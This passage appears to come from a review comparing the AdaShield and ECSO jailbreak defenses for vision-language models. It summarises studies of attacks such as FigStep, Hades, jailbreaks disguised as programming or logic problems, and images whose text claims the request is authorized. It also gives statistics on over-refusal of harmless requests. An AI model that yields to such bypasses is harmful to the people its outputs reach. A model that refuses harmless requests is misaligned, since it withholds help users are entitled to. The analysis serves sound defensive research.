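| Model | False alarms on MME / MMBench / MM-Vet (%) | MMBench score | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.50 / 1.23 / 0.46 | 64.6 → 64.2 | 30.5 → 30.6 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 1.93 / 4.24 / 0.46 | 66.5 → 66.1 | 33.9 → 34.4 |
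| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 0.20 / 0.20 / 1.10 | 66.7 → 66.5 | 33.9 → 33.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.26 / 2.88 / 4.59 | 59.7 → 59.1 | 49.6 → 49.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 0.08 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 49.3 → 49.3 | 33.3 → 33.3 |

MMBench scores fell by at most 0.6 points. The small gains on MM-Vet are no larger than the variation in GPT-4's grading. On the reasoning part of MME, LLaVA and ShareGPT4V gained 1.4 and 4.3 points out of 800. The team speculates that writing a caption draws out useful background knowledge.

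These scores barely measure the quality of the second answer, because so few questions got one. LLaVA's 0.46% on MM-Vet is one question out of 218. For the same reason, the query-aware caption barely affects the totals. When the team replaced it with a general caption on ShareGPT4V, the MMBench score fell only from 66.1 to 65.8. But the elephant example suggests that the choice of caption can be decisive for a flagged question.

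As with AdaShield's ability scores, the false-alarm rates reveal little about harmless questions on dangerous subjects, where they could be much higher.

### Does closing the eyes matter?

In one test, Gou and colleagues put the image back in the last step alongside the caption. LLaVA's harmless rate on MM-SafetyBench fell in all eight categories, by between 1.0 points (pornography) and 26.8 points (illegal activity). On VLSafe it fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The team concludes that leaving out the image is the key to safer answers.

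Removing the image accounts for only part of ECSO's improvement. With the image left in place, the harmless rate on MM-SafetyBench drops by an average of 14.3 points to about 72%, compared with 48.8% without any defense. ECSO therefore keeps around 60% of its improvement on that benchmark, and about 90% on VLSafe. Removing the image clearly helps, especially when it carries the harmful words, but much of the benefit must come from flagging the first answer, describing the image in text, or asking for a harmless reply. The team tested the safety wording separately and found that it helped but couldn't solve the problem on its own.

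A simpler design stops after the self-check and returns a fixed refusal. The team tried this on LLaVA and reports only the ability scores, which were slightly lower: 30.0 compared with 30.6 on MM-Vet, and 63.83 compared with 64.18 on MMBench. One flagged question on MM-Vet can account for at most 0.46 points, so part of the 0.6-point gap must be noise in the grading.

A fixed refusal would be at least as safe as ECSO, since a flagged request could never receive a harmful second answer. The caption and second answer therefore benefit the user, by giving someone with a harmless question another chance at a real answer and sometimes by explaining a refusal. Whether this justifies the extra steps depends on how often the self-check is wrong about the questions people actually ask, which the ability benchmarks don't measure well.

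Building a VLM can weaken its language model's safety, so Gou and colleagues also tried using the original, unmodified language model for the last step with four of the VLMs. InternLM-XComposer's harmless rate rose from 81.6% to 89.0% on VLSafe and from 78.5% to 82.0% on MM-SafetyBench. The other three changed by less than two points, and LLaVA did slightly worse on MM-SafetyBench. The team left this variation out of ECSO because it requires keeping two language models in memory.

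### Using ECSO to make training data

ECSO's second answers can also be used for safety fine-tuning. The team ran LLaVA with ECSO on VLGuard, which has about 3,000 requests with answers written by GPT-4. They kept the 232 requests where LLaVA flagged its first answer, and paired each with ECSO's new answer. Training on these pairs alone damaged the model's general ability, so they mixed in 150 unflagged requests with LLaVA's original answers.

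The resulting model was safer on MM-SafetyBench than one trained on 232 of VLGuard's own examples and 200 unflagged ones. Its MME score stayed at 1,727 after training, while the VLGuard version's fell to 1,680. Without the unflagged examples, the two were about equally safe, so the main advantage of ECSO's answers is that they preserve ability. Gou and colleagues suggest that training on text a model wrote itself disrupts it less.

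This doesn't make ECSO a replacement for a curated dataset, because the comparison used less than a tenth of VLGuard, and plain ECSO was still safer in most categories than the model trained on ECSO's answers. It is also a little worrying that LLaVA flagged only 232 of its answers, equal to about 12% of the roughly 2,000 VLGuard requests that involve a harmful image or question. Either LLaVA answered most of the others safely or its self-check missed many harmful answers, and the paper doesn't report which.

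### Where the method can fail

ECSO can only recover safety that the language model already has. For this reason, Gou and colleagues left five MM-SafetyBench categories out of their main results: political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. On these categories, with images that combined a picture and a phrase, LLaVA's harmless rate rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. The paper gives identical figures for ShareGPT4V, so one set is probably a copying error. Qwen-VL-Chat rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, and mPLUG-Owl2 fell slightly. InternLM-XComposer improved more, from 10.7% to 25.0%, mainly because it declined more questions about government decisions.

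These categories require models to give disclaimers or withhold political opinions, which they rarely did even when the question was plain text. The self-check is also a poor fit, because it tests whether an answer is harmful, and sensible tax advice without a disclaimer is not harmful in any ordinary sense. Still, leaving out these categories matters when comparing ECSO with AdaShield, whose results cover all 13. Over all 13, LLaVA's 86.4% would fall to about 54%.

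Even in the eight categories that suit ECSO, the defense depends on the self-check. If the check misses a harmful answer, the user receives that answer unchanged, and ECSO doesn't generate a caption or a second answer.

Perturbation-based attacks raise a further problem, because the model that checks the answer and writes the caption is the model under attack. In the paper's one example, MiniGPT-4 received an optimized image and a request for hate speech against humanity. The image corrupted the caption so badly that it contained hate speech and no description of the picture. The last step, which used this caption without the image, still produced a refusal.

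One success is weak evidence, particularly because the attacker had optimized that image to draw out harmful text, not to defeat ECSO. An attacker who knew about ECSO could try to make an image that also causes the self-check to miss the harmful text, since the self-check includes the image by default. Gou and colleagues found that the self-check was about as accurate without the image, so leaving the image out of that step would be a simple precaution.

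## How have the two defenses done in other researchers' tests?

A fair comparison of the two defenses needs the same models, attacks and judge for both. The original papers report similar attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, 15.2% with AdaShield-A and 13.6% with ECSO, but their tests differed. The AdaShield paper used the 13-billion-parameter model, 13 categories and a keyword judge, while the ECSO paper used the 7-billion-parameter model, eight categories and GPT-4 as the judge.

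### AdaShield on six open models

Weng and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and turned each into three attacks. Two follow the designs of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The third, Hades, combines text with a generated picture that the attacker makes more harmful over several rounds. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, so the score did not depend on whether an answer contained apologetic phrases. The table gives the average ASR over six open models, in percent. The AdaShield-S column comes from Weng and colleagues' preprint.

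| Attack | No defense | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Hades | 26.4 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

These results are good independent support for AdaShield against structure-based attacks. The one setback was on Qwen-VL, where AdaShield-S raised Hades's success rate from 11% to 16%, while AdaShield-A lowered it to 0.6%. The highest attack success rate with AdaShield-A was 10.9%, for Hades against the larger MiniGPT-4.

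AdaShield-A may have had an advantage because its prompt pool again seems to have contained examples in the same formats as the attacks it faced. Its reported success rates all fit a test on 175 requests, not 200, which suggests that the team set 25 aside to build the pool.

For comparison, safety fine-tuning on VLGuard stopped every attack on both LLaVA models, including the perturbation-based attacks, which Weng and colleagues did not test against AdaShield. But on Qwen-VL, FigStep still succeeded 33% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 0% under AdaShield-A.

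The effects on ordinary questions are harder to interpret. These are MM-Vet scores out of 100:

| Model | No defense | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.6 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 19.7 | 24.7 |

LLaVA-1.5's score halved, although Weng and colleagues describe the impact as minimal to positive. Wang and colleagues had measured a loss of only 0.5 points on the larger version of that model. Big changes in either direction are odd, because AdaShield-A should add nothing to a question that doesn't resemble an attack. Many MM-Vet questions may have passed the similarity threshold and received a defense prompt, but Weng and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

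### A direct comparison, with altered versions

Wei and colleagues tested both defenses on three open models and compared the results with those of their own method, which edits the model's internal states. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three checks (a keyword list and two safety classifiers) flagged the answer as harmful.

They tested a simplified version of each defense. For AdaShield, they used AdaShield-S, the version with a fixed prompt. They removed the self-check from ECSO, arguing that any defense could include one, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B write the captions for all three models. ECSO therefore replaced the image with a caption in every request, even when the first answer would have been harmless.

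The table shows ASR in percent for images that combine a picture with a written phrase. The written request is itself harmful in the "open" rows, while only the image is harmful in the "hidden" rows.

| Model | Attack | No defense | AdaShield-S | ECSO without self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench, open | 81.4 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| | MM-SafetyBench, hidden | 67.2 | 45.8 | 26.8 |
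| | Hades, hidden | 67.0 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | MM-SafetyBench, open | 73.1 | 13.1 | 17.3 |
| | MM-SafetyBench, hidden | 62.3 | 13.7 | 25.2 |
| | Hades, hidden | 66.8 | 11.6 | 49.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | MM-SafetyBench, open | 73.1 | 33.3 | 28.3 |
| | MM-SafetyBench, hidden | 47.7 | 27.1 | 33.6 |
| | Hades, hidden | 67.7 | 20.5 | 30.1 |

Both defenses helped in every row, but neither was consistently better. AdaShield-S had the lower rate in six of the nine rows, including all three for ShareGPT4V, while ECSO did much better on LLaVA with MM-SafetyBench. The results seem to depend as much on the model as on the defense.

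The remaining failure rates are much higher than in the original papers. For ECSO, this is probably partly because this test used all 13 MM-SafetyBench categories, including the five that Gou and colleagues left out of their main results. Removing the self-check should, if anything, have made ECSO look safer, because the check could no longer let a harmful answer through.

It also made ECSO look worse on ordinary questions. On LLaVA, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, fell from 64.0% to 57.8%. On InternVL it fell from 81.4% to 69.3%. The published ECSO would have kept the image for nearly all of these questions, assuming its false alarms were as rare as Gou and colleagues found on other benchmarks. (The MM-Vet scores for ECSO are no help, because the paper prints 30.1 for all three models, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

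The team did use AdaShield-S much as its designers intended, but it still cut LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy from 64.0% to 39.5% and ShareGPT4V's from 62.7% to 39.6%. InternVL lost only 2.8 points. About half of the ScienceQA test questions come without an image, so a prompt that starts by telling the model to examine one may have confused the smaller models. The damage looked much milder on MM-Vet, where LLaVA lost 4.8 points with AdaShield-S.

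Wei and colleagues' own method did better than both defenses on most of these tests, but API customers can't use it. On LLaVA, it reduced the success rate of the open MM-SafetyBench attack to 11.7% and left ScienceQA accuracy unchanged.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal more directly than an ability benchmark can. They asked models protected by AdaShield-S to describe safe pictures and to answer MM-SafetyBench's reworded questions, which have no harmful content without their images. The models often refused in both tests.

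The second test is weaker because some of its questions make no sense without the missing picture, as the team acknowledges, so declining to answer them can be reasonable. The position of the defense prompt may also have affected the results. The team seems to have put it after the user's request, but the prompt's last sentence, which is meant to limit over-refusal, refers to "the following instructions", and nothing follows it there. Even so, asking for a description of a safe picture is clearly harmless, and a defense that often blocks such requests has a serious problem.

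In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would refuse or comply with each request, and compared its probabilities of refusing harmful and harmless ones. Some defenses raise both probabilities, which the researchers call a safety shift. Others widen the gap between the two, which they call harmfulness discrimination.

Without a defense, the average refusal probability was 0.60 for harmful requests and 0.41 for harmless ones. A general reminder to be responsible, similar in spirit to AdaShield-S, raised these to 0.72 and 0.47. Replacing the image with a caption, which is ECSO's central idea, gave 0.71 and 0.40. The caption therefore increased refusals of harmful requests by nearly as much as the reminder did, without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

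That advantage mostly disappeared when the models wrote real answers. For MM-SafetyBench, the next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, then the percentage of harmless requests it answered.

| Defense | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 98 | 10 / 97 |
| General reminder | 12 / 96 | 18 / 96 |
| Caption in place of the image | 16 / 95 | 22 / 93 |
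| Both | 96 / 25 | 60 / 80 |

On its own, the caption blocked slightly more harmful requests than the reminder, but it also blocked slightly more harmless ones. Both methods helped only a little. They are simplified forms of the two defenses, without AdaShield's detailed instructions or ECSO's self-check, so these small gains don't contradict the larger ones reported elsewhere.

The last row shows the risk of combining the two ideas. Together they made the smaller model refuse nearly everything, including three-quarters of the harmless requests. It answered only 16% of the requests in MOSSBench, a benchmark with harmless requests that look suspicious. The combination was more balanced when the model received the image along with the caption. The smaller model then refused 34% of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests and answered 96% of the harmless ones.

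ECSO's self-check should limit this kind of damage, but Long and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether it stays selective on suspicious-looking questions.

### ECSO on commercial models

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested ECSO on five commercial models. Unlike the attacks ECSO was built for, theirs disguise a harmful written request as a programming task or a formal logic problem and require no image. The team sent 100 such requests to each model, first alone and then with an unrelated image, a white strip with a typed sentence about a mountain landscape.

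These are the attack success rates with ECSO in place, in percent:

| Model | Programming, text only → with image | Logic, text only → with image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 → 32 | 67 → 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 → 21 | 55 → 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 → 10 | 59 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 → 4 | 62 → 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 0 | 56 → 41 |

On text-only requests ECSO did almost nothing. Programming attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with it and 83% without it. Attaching the image brought the rate down to 10%. The image had little effect without ECSO, and a blank canvas or a photograph of a rabbit worked about as well as the typed sentence. (Claude's 1% reflects a filter on Anthropic's API, which returned empty responses to most of the programming attacks.)

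The researchers suggest that ECSO starts its safety steps only when a request includes an image, whatever the image shows. They call this a hypothesis because they can't inspect the commercial systems. But they ran ECSO in their own code, and in describing one example, they say that the code returns the first answer unchecked when there is no image. ECSO was therefore inactive for the text-only requests, so the identical 83% rates are expected.

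This makes the result easier to understand and to fix. The self-check doesn't need an image, so a defender could run it on every answer.

A second detail casts doubt on the size of the improvement. In the worked example about making a truck emit black smoke, the self-check and the final step both receive the original request in plain English. A real defender would have only the disguised version. If the code used the original request throughout the experiment, part of ECSO's success came from giving the model an openly harmful question that it could already refuse. Rerunning the experiment with only the disguised text would show how much of the improvement remains.

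Attaching an image to every request would be a bad defense in any case. With no other defense in place, the unrelated image raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 3–22%, depending on the model, to 20–79%. The rise was largest on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 11% to 78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 3% to 62%. ECSO added at most 7 percentage points, so most of the over-refusal came from the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to safety behavior that any image can trigger, and they don't recommend attaching one to every request.

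They also tried adding the image only when a separate detector model flagged the request as disguised. This kept refusals of harmless requests on Flash-Lite at 11%. The detector caught the programming disguise almost every time, which lowered the ASR for those requests from 89% to 10%. But it detected only 12% to 16% of the logic problems, and their ASR fell only from 49% to 42%.

### Attackers who know about the defense

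An attacker who knows that ECSO will describe the image can choose one that exploits this. Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o mini with 50 requests per attack. They used text in an attached picture to claim that the request was authorized and to tell the model not to refuse. For the programming disguise, the ASR with ECSO rose from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without a defense. For the logic disguise, it rose only from 10% to 12%.

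They also added an opening that told the model to start with a harmless sentence and leave out warnings. This barely helped the attacker, and combining it with the picture cut the programming ASR to 2%, because the pushy wording led the model to refuse in 46 of the 50 responses.

The increase from 6% to 24% means 12 successes instead of 3. Most of the 12 were empty program outlines without usable harmful content, so the real gain was probably smaller. But two fairly crude attempts against one small model are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues did not try the obvious next step of hiding the harmful request in the attached picture, and they did not optimize an image to fool the self-check. They present the result only as evidence that ECSO isn't trivial to bypass.

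### Do simple typographic attacks still work?

Zhang and colleagues believe that the leading closed models have largely fixed the weakness that FigStep exploited. Their disguised requests succeeded no more often as pictures of text than as typed text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate for requests disguised as set theory problems fell from 54% when typed to 34% as pictures. In 2023, moving a request into a picture raised the success rate on most open models.

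This is reasonable evidence of progress, but it isn't a test of FigStep. The requests were already disguised before being turned into images, and a model may fail to follow a page of set theory in an image for reasons unrelated to safety. Most of the five models were small, fast versions, and Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash before the last experiments. The gap also persisted in Azulay and colleagues' 2026 tests of frontier models.

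Open models have improved too. Wei and colleagues measured undefended success rates for openly harmful requests with a matching picture and phrase:

| Model | Hades | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

RedTeam2K is a set of 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories. On Qwen3-VL, even a perfect defense could prevent only a few more harmful answers per hundred of these, so losing several points on ordinary questions would be hard to justify. A defense could be easier to justify when the harm is only in the image, but Wei and colleagues did not test that on the Qwen models.

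When image-based attacks get through, a defense prompt has to direct the model's attention to the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt called SAGE, which tells the model to check each request for harm but doesn't mention images. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it cut the success rate of typed set-theory attacks from 54% to 4%. When the same content was in a picture, the rate only fell from 34% to 33%. AdaShield's prompt tells the model to inspect the image, so it might do better, but the study didn't test it.
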